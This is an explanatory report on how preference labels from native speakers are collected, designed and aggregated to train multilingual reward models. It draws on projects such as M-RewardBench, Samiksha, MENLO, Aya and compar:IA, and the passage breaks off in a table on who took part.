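# Collecting preference labels from native speakers to train multilingual reward models

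## What native-speaker labels are for and how a judge learns from them

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person thinks is better. Developers of language models collect many of these labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then use the scores to train the language model itself. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Developers still trained and tested reward models mainly in English when Gureja, Miranda and colleagues published *M-REWARDBENCH* (2024), a test of such models in 23 other languages. Programmes that ask native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian or Yoruba to compare answers are meant to supply the missing labels.

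Developers ask people to judge answers because nobody can write down a formula for a good one. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The textbook divides training into three steps. First, a team trains a language model to follow instructions. It then collects preference pairs, each with one prompt, two answers and a label for the better one, and trains the reward model on them. Finally, the policy model, the one people will use, writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy model towards the kinds of answer that scored well.

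A worker in Jakarta who labels a few hundred pairs therefore affects the policy model only indirectly. The labels shape how the reward model scores answers, and it then scores far more Indonesian answers than anyone will read, so a flaw the labellers overlook can affect many of them. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy model directly on the labelled pairs. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses a formula of the same form as the one below.

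### From a pair to a score

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of 350 million to 70 billion parameters for the starting model.

What ties that number to a human label is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person would choose the first answer:

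P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then makes the labels people actually gave as probable as possible, which amounts to making this loss small:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model currently gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37, and training will widen the gap a little. If the annotator clicked the wrong button and the label favours the answer with 0.4, the gap becomes −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. How strongly a pair pushes on the scores equals one minus the probability. Because the model already had the order right in this example, the mistaken label pushes more than twice as hard (0.69) as the correct one (0.31).

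The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. As Lambert points out, scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as any other pair with that gap. So if Hindi answers average 0.9 and Spanish answers average 1.5, that doesn't mean the Spanish answers are better, because no labeler compared a Hindi answer with a Spanish one.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several limits of the formula: it doesn't allow ties, it assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C, and it reduces all of an answer's qualities to one number. A speaker who finds one answer more accurate and the other more courteous must still give a single label, and the reward model is trained without any record of the conflict.

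### Judges that write before they decide

A judge can be a reward model of this kind or a language model that reads the prompt and both answers, writes a comparison, and ends with a verdict. Gureja and colleagues told the language model which language the question was in and which language the answer should be in. They asked it for a short explanation followed by a final letter, A or B, and warned it against favouring longer answers or the one that comes first.

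A score-only judge needs one pass through the network, while a reasoning judge takes more time and computing because it generates text for every comparison. However, a reasoning judge can work from an instruction alone, before anyone has collected a label. A native speaker can also read its explanation and notice a misunderstood idiom, which a bare score of 0.4 would not reveal, though the explanation may not be the real cause of the verdict.

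A reasoning judge learns from labels differently. Developers train it to imitate written reasoning that ends in the right verdict, or reward it when its verdict matches the label. *mR3* (2025), a multilingual judge that reasons before scoring, takes some of its training data from human votes on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. These votes cover 126 languages, but 52% are in English, followed by Polish at 10%, Russian at 7% and Chinese at 5%. *mR3* also uses HelpSteer3-Preference, which has about 40,000 human-labelled pairs in 13 languages. Several of its other sources are test questions translated from English.

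On M-RewardBench, which measures how often a judge picks the answer marked "chosen", the reasoning judges of 2024 scored 3% lower on average in other languages than in English, and score-only judges scored more than 8% lower. The larger drop is probably not inherent to score-only judges. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports 88.2% across the 23 languages for a newer score-only judge, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge of any kind in the 2024 results. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer general-purpose model used as a reasoning judge, reached 90.8%.

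### Demonstrations, ratings and comparisons

The word "feedback" is often used for three different things that people can give a training programme. A demonstration is an answer that a person writes or edits for the model to imitate. A rating is a score for a single answer, say from 1 to 5. A comparison is a choice between two answers to the same prompt.

Demonstrations train the policy model, but a judge can't learn from them alone because it needs a better and a worse answer to compare. When a person writes a demonstration by improving existing text, a team can create this pair by keeping the original. In *Tower+* (2025), professional linguists corrected the output of the translation model's predecessor, and each corrected version was treated as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. *CAPO* (2025) applies the same idea to eight translation directions out of English,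 with 100 corrected sentences per direction for training. Such pairs take little extra work if the corrections already exist. However, the preferred answer is always the human's, so the pairs teach a judge little about choosing between two fluent machine answers, which is its main task.

A judge can learn from ratings, usually after they are converted into pairs. For the translation part of M-RewardBench, Gureja and colleagues started from a dataset in which human translators had scored five versions of each source text from 1 to 6. They took the highest-rated and lowest-rated versions as an easy pair, and built hard pairs from two of the other three. Raters can use the same scale differently, so when different people rate the two answers in a pair, the label may reflect only that difference. Direct comparisons avoid this problem because the same person sees both answers at once. Lambert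 describes training on comparisons as the common practice, with ratings often kept as extra information.

In a comparison, the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one shown, so both may be wrong.

### The shortcuts that native labels compete with

Native-speaker labels are slow and expensive to collect, and Lambert observes that many new teams skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. He also reports that no open model of 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. A programme that wants to hire native speakers has to show that their labels will provide something the cheaper options do not.

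The simplest of those routes is to translate the prompt and both answers from English and keep the English label. This fails for some prompts. Gureja and colleagues removed items such as a request for two rhymes for "moon", whose correct answers ("soon", "loon") stop being correct once translated. Errors involving local facts are harder to catch. An English answer that tells the reader to ring 911 keeps its "chosen" label in Hindi, although the emergency number in India is 112. Politeness is harder still, because English has one "you" where Hindi has three, and a Spanish speaker must often decide between *tú* and *usted*. The English label carries no information about that choice, so the translation system picks a form by default and the judge doesn't learn when that form is rude.

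Translationese is wording that is grammatical but shows its foreign origin, and it appears in model output as well as in translations. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) had six open models write descriptions for 3,722 Wikipedia topics in English, Chinese and French, and measured how far each model's vocabulary differed from that of native writers. Lower scores are better, and comparing human texts with other human texts gives the baseline. In English, the best model scored 23.3 against a human baseline of 23.1. The gap was wider in Chinese (33.3 against 25.9) and French (28.7 against 24.3). If both answers in a pair sound translated, the label cannot teach a judge to penalize translationese.

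The other shortcut is to have a strong model do the labelling, and teams often combine the two shortcuts. Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages. For each prompt, one model wrote an answer directly in the target language, and an older model wrote an answer in English that was then machine-translated. A reward model ranked the translated answer second 91% of the time, which the researchers welcomed because it steered their policy model away from translationese. The policy model improved, according to GPT-4 Turbo, which acted as judge and preferred it to its starting point in 54.4% of comparisons.

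The reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87.3% of rankings across the 23 languages, but this doesn't prove its labels were good, because two models that learned mostly from English may well share mistakes. The 91% doesn't prove that the labeller could recognize natural-sounding language either, because the translated answers also came from the weaker model.

There is evidence that model judges lean the other way, toward machine-translated text, when the comparison is fairer. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took human-written text in 30 languages and machine-translated each item into another language and back. They asked GPT-4o to choose between the original and the back-translated version, in both orders, and counted how often it picked the back-translated version both times. The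 bias was small in well-resourced languages and markedly larger in those with little data, where a team is most tempted to let a model do the labelling. This first test used a parallel dataset, with the same passages in every language, so much of the "human" text was probably itself human translation, but the bias also appeared on two other datasets.

Model labellers also have a weakness unrelated to language. *Tower+* found that reward models built on Gemma 2 over-preferred Gemma 2's own answers, so it dropped those reward models.

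None of this makes native labels indispensable, and the *CROCO* experiments suggest that English-trained judges work rather well in other languages. But accuracy on M-RewardBench cannot settle whether native labels are needed. Its general pairs are translations, and the answer counted as correct is the one English speakers preferred, so a judge that perfectly reproduced English speakers' preferences in Hindi would score 100% on those pairs.

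### How native speakers judged the translated labels

Gureja and colleagues looked into this themselves, on a small scale. Authors of the paper who are native or expert speakers of Indonesian and Spanish gave their own preferences on 50 randomly sampled items, for comparison with the labels from English. The account of that exercise contains examples of disagreement but no agreement rate. The paper's agreement figures belong to a separate sample, of unstated size, which also covers Hindi:

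| Language | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% |

The Hindi and Indonesian figures cannot come from exactly 50 items, because every percentage would then be a multiple of two. The first column deserves more weight than the second, which includes labels that changed after the authors conferred with the annotators. Taken at face value, the first column means that speakers initially rejected 13% to 20% of the labels carried over from English.

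One of the Indonesian examples from the 50-item exercise asks about the effects of deliberately taking a large number of sleeping pills. One answer declines to give any information, and the other explains that doing so can cause serious complications and even death. The native speaker disagreed with the English label, but the paper's table marks the refusal as "chosen" without making clear who chose it, so we can't tell which answer the native speaker preferred. The example also doesn't establish a cultural difference, because two English speakers could easily disagree about the same pair. Ruling that out would require showing the English originals to new English speakers and counting how often they reverse the labels too.

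Fifty items are enough to show that reversals happen, and to distinguish a set of labels that mostly survives translation from one that does no better than chance, but they are too few to measure the rate of agreement precisely. If 40 of 50 labels match, the observed agreement is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, so 50 items could not distinguish the Spanish figure in the table from the Indonesian one. A random draw of 50 from M-RewardBench's general items would also contain only about five from the ordinary chat category, where the reasoning judges disagreed most with their own English verdicts. Roughly 25 would test reasoning, chiefly mathematics and code, because about half of the general items do. Estimating the true rate to within three points either way would take about 680 items per language, and as many again for each category reported separately.

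## Designing the comparison that native speakers will judge

Before hiring annotators, a programme has to choose its prompts, decide what annotators should look for in the answers, and set the options they can click. These choices limit what a reward model can learn from the labels. If no prompt touches on local customs, for example, the labels will carry no information about them, however good the annotators are.

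### Prompts that speakers write

The most direct way to get native prompts is to pay speakers to write them. Bhat, Hamna and colleagues did this in *Samiksha* to evaluate language models in Indian English and ten other Indian languages. They first asked 14 civil society organisations what people want to know about healthcare, law, education and finance, and grouped the replies into themes such as maternal health or loans. Workers for Karya, a social enterprise that pays people in India for data work, then wrote questions they would actually ask an expert or a chatbot. Language experts rejected questions that read like an exam paper, were too generic, named the theme outright or copied the supplied examples.

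The project's final set has 23,785 questions, with at least 500 for each language and domain. One Kannada speaker with diabetes disliked taking tablets and asked how to manage without them. A Marathi speaker's family wanted them to become a doctor, but they were more interested in computing.

Prompt writers leave out what seems obvious to them, and this affects the labels. A Bengali speaker in India has little reason to name the country, so some models, which had received the topic and language but no location, answered as if the user lived in Bangladesh. When asked about paying an electricity bill online, one model recommended Bangladeshi payment services instead of Indian ones. If a programme doesn't supply a location, its labels will partly reward models for happening to assume the right one.

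*INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) uses 522 Indonesian prompts. Native speakers wrote many of them from scratch, but the team adapted mathematics and coding tasks from educational resources and websites, and based summarization tasks on existing articles and essays. This seems a sensible way to save effort, since writing mathematics problems requires little knowledge of Indonesian life.

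### Prompts from chat logs and templates

Researchers can take prompts from chat logs instead of writing new ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took the prompts for its 8,063 multilingual items from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered up to April 2023. The dataset roughly keeps ShareGPT's language proportions, so 30.2% of the multilingual items are in Chinese and only 2.1%, about 170, are in Indonesian. None are in Hindi or any African language. The researchers suspect that the multilingual prompts are easy because people expected little from 2023 models in languages other than English.

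Filtering narrows the range further, because annotators are instructed to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. That would exclude much of the material in three of *Samiksha*'s four domains, so a judge trained on this dataset learns from few of the questions that mattered most in the Indian project.

Prompt templates may suit a programme that covers dozens of languages. For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) wrote English prompts with blanks for the country, the nationality or a local holiday. Native speakers from each region then translated the prompts and filled in the blanks. This produced about 137 prompts for each of 47 language varieties, including Mexican Spanish and romanized Egyptian Arabic, with similar coverage in each.

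The researchers concede that prompts written independently in each language would better capture how its speakers structure a conversation, but they chose to use native speakers' time for judging answers. The templates may also have fixed the user's point of view. In several published examples the user is a visitor, such as someone staying with a host family during a holiday who wants to know how to help with the preparations. People who grew up with the holiday rarely need to ask this. A judge trained mostly on such prompts could learn to recognize good explanations for outsiders but not good answers for people who already know the culture.

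None of these projects compared different sources of prompts, so the choice rests on these arguments. Speaker-written prompts seem worth their cost for a single language, while templates make more sense for comparing many languages.

### Scales and ties

*HelpSteer3-Preference* uses a six-step scale on which either answer can be "slightly better", "better" or "much better", plus a seventh option for when neither is valid. Annotators first rate each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness. The gap in helpfulness then guides the strength of the preference: up to one point for "slightly better", one or two for "better", and at least two for "much better". Annotators also justify their choice in 10 to 50 words of English, which lets an English-speaking team read the reasons but rules out annotators who can't write English.

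The scale has no option for a tie, so annotators who see no difference must slightly prefer the shorter answer. Because of this rule, the reward model can learn to favour short answers from pairs in which nobody had a preference. Wang and colleagues collect three to five annotations per pair, keep the three that agree most, and round their average to a whole number. If all three annotators find the answers equal and follow the rule, they all vote for the shorter one, and the pair enters training as a real preference. If two slightly prefer the first answer and one slightly prefers the second, the average rounds to zero and the pair is left out of training.

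Preference strength may also mean different things in different parts of the dataset. Labels in the English and coding parts cluster around "better" in either direction, while the multilingual labels cluster around a tie. The researchers suggest that the multilingual annotators, who were supplied by a different vendor, Translated, may have hedged more, or that the easier multilingual prompts may have produced answers of similar quality. A team that trains on preference strength should check for such differences before mixing languages.

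*MENLO* shows annotators two answers side by side, in random order, and asks them to rate each from 1 to 5. Ties are allowed, and the difference between the ratings gives the preference. Unlike a plain comparison, this format distinguishes a tie between two answers rated 2 from a tie between two answers rated 5, which call for different responses from the developer.

*INDOPREF* gets more pairs from each prompt by having annotators read five answers, rate each from 1 to 5 for relevance and fluency, and pick one overall favourite. Five answers form ten possible pairs, and the team obtained 4,099 pairs from 522 prompts. But annotators have to keep five texts in mind at once. The pairs also share prompts and answers, so they contain less independent information than 4,099 pairs from separate prompts would.

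### Last when rated alone, second when compared

*Samiksha* used two formats, which produced very different model rankings. In the first, annotators saw a single answer and responded to four questions about it. Two of these, on content and language, asked them to tick any faults on a list, such as "repetitive or too long" or spelling mistakes. On each, an answer scored 3 with no faults, 2 with one and 1 with two or more. The other two asked how far they would trust the answer and how well it showed an understanding of their local context, each on a three-step scale. The overall score was the average of the four.

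In the second format, annotators saw two answers to the same question and chose whether the first was better, the second was better, both were good, or both were bad. They chose the first answer 37.6% of the time and the second 38.1%, so order made little difference overall.

GPT-5 came last of 14 models when annotators rated answers one at a time. When they compared answers, it came second, behind Gemma-3-27B-Instruct, though it ranked first in Kannada and Telugu.

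Length is one possible explanation, though the study doesn't establish the cause. After reading a sample of the answers, Bhat and colleagues described GPT-5's as wordy, full of jargon and short on practical guidance for Indian users. The list of faults penalizes wordiness and gives no extra credit for thoroughness, while someone comparing two answers may forgive the longer one's length because it covers more.

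The scoring may also exaggerate small differences. The best model averaged 2.68, and GPT-5, in last place, averaged about 2.43. Each score is the average of four questions, so a gap of 0.25 equals one step on one question, such as a single extra fault. GPT-5 ranked in the bottom five on all four questions, so its low place was not due to just one of them. Still, last place means its answers had slightly more faults than the others, not that they were bad.

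The two tasks showed different numbers of answers and also asked different questions. One asked about particular faults and the other asked for an overall winner, so either difference could have affected GPT-5's result. *MENLO*'s format could help separate the two effects, because its annotators give ratings while looking at both answers.

Much of the disagreement that Bhat and colleagues found between human and model judges may come from the choice of format. Their human annotators ranked GPT-5 last in one format but near the top when they compared answers. Four language models used as judges ranked it first, and Bhat and colleagues treat the contrast with its last place among humans as a fundamental disagreement about quality. A programme can check whether it has the same problem by running both formats on a few hundred answers before it commits to one.

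### Why "both bad" was so common

Annotators chose "both bad" in 23.8% of comparisons and "both good" in 0.6%. Bhat and colleagues conclude that the models often struggle. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the single ratings, which averaged 2.57 out of 3.

Annotators could perhaps usually find a reason to prefer one of two good answers, but picking the better of two bad ones may have felt like endorsing it. They may also have clicked "both bad" to get past a tiring pair quickly. In Tamil, annotators chose "both bad" 39.3% of the time, which could reflect poor Tamil answers or the habits of one group of annotators. A team could test these guesses by asking annotators to rate each answer separately whenever they click it.

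The question matters for cost, because neither option produces a preference pair. About a quarter of *Samiksha*'s comparisons would be useless for training a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. The rule for combining votes can increase the loss. Wang and colleagues discard a pair if even one annotator marks both answers as invalid. If three annotators each did that 23.8% of the time, independently, 56% of the pairs would be lost. The real loss would be smaller, since people tend to object to the same bad answers. Wang and colleagues also reserve this mark for egregious cases, in which both answers score 1 or 2 for helpfulness.

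### Saying what "better" means

An annotator who has to pick the better answer must decide what counts. *MENLO* divides native-like quality into four dimensions, and each prompt tests one of them:

| Dimension | What annotators judge | What an example prompt asks |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Whether the answer is as clear, coherent and grammatical as an expert native speaker's | Which one change the model itself would make to the country's education system, and why |
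| Tone | Whether the answer is helpful, insightful, engaging and fair | For a reply to someone who has felt stuck for weeks |
| Localized tone | Whether it uses local expressions and respects local culture | How to request a second helping politely at a friend's family gathering |
| Localized factuality | Whether it is true, complete and grounded in the local context | What a guest might do to help prepare for a holiday, and what the tasks symbolize |

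The two kinds of tone are based on the sociolinguist Allan Bell's 1984 argument that speakers adjust their style to their audience. If he is right, native speakers have no single way of writing an answer, so a prompt has to make clear who is talking to whom.

In a pilot, the researchers rated answers for localized tone in five languages they speak themselves (Bengali, German, Hindi, Italian and Russian) and could not agree reliably. They then refined the prompts and broke each broad quality into parts that an annotator can look for. A helpful tone, for example, now requires both an attempt to help and some emotional engagement. For each type of question, a written guide describes the criteria for each score from 1 to 5. The team also built its own annotation tool and tested annotators before letting them start.

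In the pilot, 75% of pairs of ratings for the same answer were within one point of each other. In the full dataset, the figure for the same five languages rose to 84%, although in Italian it fell from 79% to 71%. The measure is lenient, since two people picking scores from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. The prompts, guidelines, tool and annotators all changed together, so it's unclear which change helped.

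Detailed guidelines may lead annotators to report the preferences written into the guide instead of their own. *MENLO*'s fluency guide associates the top scores with bullet points, and the same scale applies to all 47 language varieties, but a good Thai or Swahili answer may not use them. Native speakers should review the guide as well as the answers, and remove rules that only describe good English.

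### Asking only what annotators can know

*Samiksha* also had a pilot, in healthcare (Hamna, Lalani and colleagues, 2025, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*). Its annotators were not medical experts and found it hard to tell whether an answer was factually correct, so the team asked about trust instead in the full study. Annotators could say they would trust the answer completely, trust it after checking it themselves, or want an expert to check it.

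Native speakers can more easily say honestly which answer they trust than which is correct, but their trust doesn't measure accuracy. A confident falsehood can win more trust than a careful answer, so a reward model trained only on trust labels could learn to reward persuasion. The labels are a useful record of how an answer comes across, but an expert still has to check the facts.

Other projects deal with the problem differently. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* may check claims with a search engine but not a language model, and they skip medical questions. *MENLO* keeps a question about facts but applies it to local matters, which residents are more likely to know. For example, it is reasonable to ask a layperson in Assam about a festival there, but not about drug doses.

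The pilot also led the team to replace the scores for relevance and completeness with the list of faults. Annotators had given top marks in most cases, and when they gave lower marks, the team struggled to tell why. A question about relevance became one about local and cultural context, with an option for questions that nobody in the annotator's area would ask. Pilot annotators had to record a spoken explanation for each of four questions, which they found difficult and slow, so the full study kept only the recording about local context. A recording is probably most useful there, because annotators can't explain with a tick box why advice would fail in a particular village.

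### Answers in the wrong language

Models sometimes reply in a language the user didn't write in, and annotators need a rule for this. Under the *HelpSteer3-Preference* instructions, annotators deduct points for coherence, and consequently for overall helpfulness, according to how much the switch harms the user. If the prompt is in Chinese, an English answer loses two points and a Japanese answer loses four, because annotators can assume the user knows English. When a prompt mixes two languages, an answer in either is acceptable.

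On a five-point scale, an otherwise perfect English answer to a Chinese prompt loses two points and scores 3, which beats a Chinese answer that scores 2. A reward model trained on such labels may learn to prefer good English answers to mediocre Chinese ones. That might suit a software engineer in Shanghai, but not a farmer who reads only Kannada and can't use an answer in English any more than one in Japanese. A programme for people who don't read English should deduct the full four points for an answer in either language.

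The rule should also cover scripts. Bhat and colleagues dropped one model from human evaluation after it answered in Latin letters, whereas *MENLO* treats romanized Hindi as a separate language variety. Both decisions are defensible, but annotators need to know which one applies before they start.

### Corrected translations as a substitute

A team that can't afford to collect new comparisons can reuse corrected translations, as *CAPO* did, with the human correction as the preferred answer. The best of these pairs isolate a single error. In one German example, the machine had left the English word "turncoat" untranslated, and the editor replaced only that word, with *Verräter*, so the label can only be about that change.

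Sometimes the editor changed nothing, so the preferred and rejected answers are identical, as in another German example printed in the paper. A reward model gives identical texts the same score, so the gap in the Bradley-Terry formula stays at zero and the pair provides no training signal. A simple search for exact matches would remove these pairs.

The researchers used the pairs to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, then had GPT-4 Turbo score its answers to general questions in seven languages. The average rose modestly, from 7.03 to 7.40 out of 10. Ordinary DPO on the same data reached only 7.09, which suggests that most of the gain came from *CAPO*'s new training formula rather than the pairs. In German the score fell from 7.43 to 7.07, even though German was one of the training languages. No native speakers rated the answers, so it is unclear whether they would have noticed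 either change.

The biggest limitation is that every prompt in the training data asks for a translation out of English. The pairs can help a judge recognize an untranslated word or a clumsy sentence, but they contain no examples of how to comfort someone, when to refuse a request, or which local office to contact about a late pension. People still have to label those cases by comparing answers.

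## Recruiting volunteers and users of public comparison sites

Some speakers will work on AI data without pay because they want the technology to handle their language or because a website lets them try many models for free. The largest multilingual volunteer project is Aya, which Cohere's research lab, Cohere For AI, started in 2023. Aya's contributors mainly wrote and edited demonstrations and rated their quality. They did not produce preference pairs, so the project is more useful as a guide to finding speakers than as a source of labels for a reward model.

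### How Aya found its contributors

The project described in *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) had six volunteer regional leads for Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America, each from the region they led. The leads selected language coordinators, called Language Ambassadors, who looked for contributors. Ambassadors had to be native speakers, while other contributors could work in any language they read and wrote comfortably. The project had 84 ambassadors, with several for some languages and none for others.

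The ambassadors also chose suitable texts in their languages, dealt with data problems and ran regular online sessions in which contributors worked together. A separate weekly meeting introduced newcomers to the platform and showed them good and bad examples. Everyone submitted a few examples before the meeting ended, so that people who got stuck could ask for help.

Organisers coordinated the work on the chat service Discord and advertised on WhatsApp, Facebook, LinkedIn or X, depending on what people in a region used. Local groups hosted events and publicised the project. Cohere For AI's *The Aya Movement at a glance* lists student developer clubs in India, a Rotaract club in Sri Lanka and a university computing faculty in Malaysia among the partners.

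The sign-in method affected who could take part. At first, contributors needed a Discord account, which few people have in some countries. When the team also accepted Google accounts, registrations jumped in several new countries. About 46% of users worked in a mobile browser, so a desktop-only tool would probably have lost many of them.

In the end, 2,997 people in 119 countries registered, including 346 in India. (A companion paper, *Aya Model* (2024), gives 110 countries.)

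### Writing, editing and rating

Aya contributors could choose from three tasks. They could write a new prompt and answer in their own language, without using a language model. They could edit an existing prompt and answer, often one of about a million machine-translated examples the team had loaded onto the platform. Or they could review someone else's edit, rating it from 1 ("much worse" than the original) to 5 ("much better").

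The reviews resemble preference labels, but the two versions often don't form a preference pair, because reviewers judged the prompt and answer together and the editor could have changed both. A team could look for edits that changed only the answer, but a judge trained on those pairs could easily learn that longer answers are better. Editing made answers 25% longer on average, partly because the guidelines encouraged people to expand one-word answers.

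The released Aya dataset has 204,114 examples in 65 languages. Contributors wrote 138,844 of them from scratch and produced the other 65,270 by editing. About two thirds of the edits improved examples that contributors had written, and the rest improved translated or template-based data.

Contributors earned two points for a new example and up to three for an edit, and a public leaderboard showed daily, weekly and overall totals. Those who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions received certificates and Aya clothing. Halfway through, the organisers added a score that took account of other contributors' reviews:

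Aya Score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ / T) × C

E is the number of edits a person made, and Q is the average rating of those edits from 1 to 5. C is the number of examples they wrote, and T₊ / T is the share of their reviewed examples that received a thumbs-up. Someone whose edits averaged 4.5 earned three times as much per edit as someone whose edits averaged 3.5, and someone with an average of 3 or less earned nothing for edits.

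After the score appeared, people contributed more and wrote longer answers. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the score, but they had no comparison group, and longer answers are not necessarily better.

### How unevenly the work fell

The number of examples per language in the dataset ranges from 79 for Kurdish to 14,597 for Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar. Half of the languages had 15 or fewer contributors, and 12 had five or fewer. One person wrote and edited all the Zulu examples, and another did the same for Sindhi.

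The average contributor was active on only five days, usually soon after joining. The Burmese group began with 35 motivated volunteers, who withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar. The ambassador for Armenian also left because of a conflict.

When so few people do the work, one person's misunderstanding can affect much of a language's data. One contributor submitted 3,684 items in English, Somali and Arabic, many of them in the wrong format. The "prompt" was the first part of a text and the "answer" was the rest, with no instruction to continue the text.

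### Where Cohere's preference pairs came from

Cohere used the Aya examples to teach its first Aya model to follow instructions, but its multilingual preference data came from models. In the experiments by Dang and colleagues, models both wrote and ranked the answers. Cohere took a similar approach with Aya Expanse, a later group of models for 23 languages. Several "teacher" models answered each prompt, and what Cohere For AI calls an arbiter picked the best answer. Cohere then trained Aya Expanse to prefer the best answers to the worst.

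Before launching Aya Expanse, Cohere For AI invited 110 ambassadors to test it in their languages and tell their communities about it, but it does not credit them with labelling these preference pairs. The lab had thousands of registered volunteers but used models for its preference data, probably for speed, since the Aya volunteers needed eight months to produce about 200,000 examples. We can infer little about label quality from this decision, because Cohere For AI reports no comparison between the arbiter's choices and those of native speakers.

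### Projects that collected comparisons

Volunteers for OpenAssistant, a 2023 open project to build a chat assistant, wrote prompts and replies, rated them, and ranked alternative replies to the same prompt. A ranking of three replies yields three preference pairs, so the rankings can be used to train a reward model directly.

Singh and colleagues report that OpenAssistant contains over 10,000 dialogues from more than 13,500 contributors. Each dialogue contains several messages, so message counts are much higher.

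Opening a project to everyone does not seem to be enough to get a broad mix of languages. English makes up 42.8% of OpenAssistant, which accepted other languages but did not make them a goal. It makes up about 2% of Aya, which appointed people to lead recruiting for particular languages and asked contributors to focus on languages other than English.

Public comparison sites also collect far more labels in some languages than in others. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The release that *mR3* used for training contains about 140,000 votes, just over half of them in English. The 122 languages outside the top four have about 36,000 votes in total, an average of about 300 each. Polish has twice as many votes as Chinese even though Chinese has more than twenty times as many speakers, so the mix of languages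 reflects who uses the site.

### A national comparison site in France

The French government runs a comparison site, compar:IA, to collect data in French. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 preference votes between October 2024 and February 2026. About 89% of the prompts were in French.

Visitors agree to the reuse of their data and can start without an account. They ask anything they like, compare answers from two unnamed models and continue the conversation if they wish. After they vote, the site shows which models they used and estimates how much energy the answers consumed. Visitors get free access to about a hundred models, but the site offers no payment, leaderboard or badges.

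The site also recruits users through workshops and the AI course of PIX, a national platform for digital skills. The team expects more than 1.5 million students to use the site through PIX in 2026, five times the number of visitors it had recorded by February, so students could come to dominate the votes. Science, technology and education already account for 32% of prompts, which Termignon and colleagues attribute partly to use in schools. Law and health account for about 3% each.

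Some votes can't be used to train a judge. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of how formatting, length and vocabulary relate to votes on the site, started with a release of roughly 208,000 reactions. Removing ties and other languages left 137,293 French votes with a clear winner, which is still almost as many as the Arena release has in all 126 of its languages. In 19% of these French comparisons, users had chosen the two models themselves, so they may have guessed which was which.

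Licences reduce the number further. The data is open, but answers from proprietary models and some open models may be used only for analysis and evaluation. In February, 29 of the 104 available models were proprietary. If the site had paired all 104 at random, about 52% of comparisons would have been between two non-proprietary models. A team that plans to train on votes from its own site should settle training rights before choosing the models.

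The French team is adapting the site to other European languages, starting with Danish, and aims for tens of thousands of votes in each.

### Volunteers for Basque and Icelandic

Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) at the University of the Basque Country gathered comparisons much faster. For *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, they ran a public comparison site for 14 days, where about 1,680 people gave 12,890 preferences, or around eight each.

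Participants judged content and language separately, choosing one answer or a tie each time. If the two judgements conflicted, the site asked which answer was better overall. The team's own 70-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4o on the quality of its Basque but was clearly behind on content, a difference that a single vote would not have shown.

The organisers offered entries in a prize draw for taking part. This attracted more people, but some rushed through comparisons to improve their chances. The team looked for suspicious behaviour, automatically and by hand, and banned those it caught.

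Sainz and colleagues used the votes to rank models and then released the votes without training on them. An earlier Basque project, *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024), machine-translated English preference data and trained on it. Both kinds of data are now available, so researchers could test whether a judge learns anything from the native votes that it does not learn from the translated labels.

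Iceland worked directly with OpenAI. According to the Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic* (2023), 40 volunteers spent several weeks helping to train GPT-4 through Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company. OpenAI says testers wrote a prompt and chose from four answers. If they were choosing the best answer, each choice could provide three preference pairs, each pairing the chosen answer with one of the others.

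The volunteers' job was to correct GPT-4's grammar, its translationese and its mistakes about Icelandic culture. OpenAI's example is Donald Duck, whom Icelanders call Andrés Önd. GPT-4 got the name right, but ChatGPT had said it was the same as in English, which an English speaker would have had no reason to doubt.

A group of 40 is easy to train and supervise, but it can't represent everyone who speaks the language. Iceland's government nevertheless saw the collaboration as a model, and *The Icelandic Approach* (Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, 2024) proposes a playbook for other languages with few digital resources.

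### Who turns up

The three largest of these efforts outside English recorded very different amounts of information about the people who took part:

| Project | What organisers recorded | Who took part most |
|---|---|---|
| Aya | Country, age range, gender, languages and dialects | Men (68%) and people aged 18 to 35 (over two thirds) |
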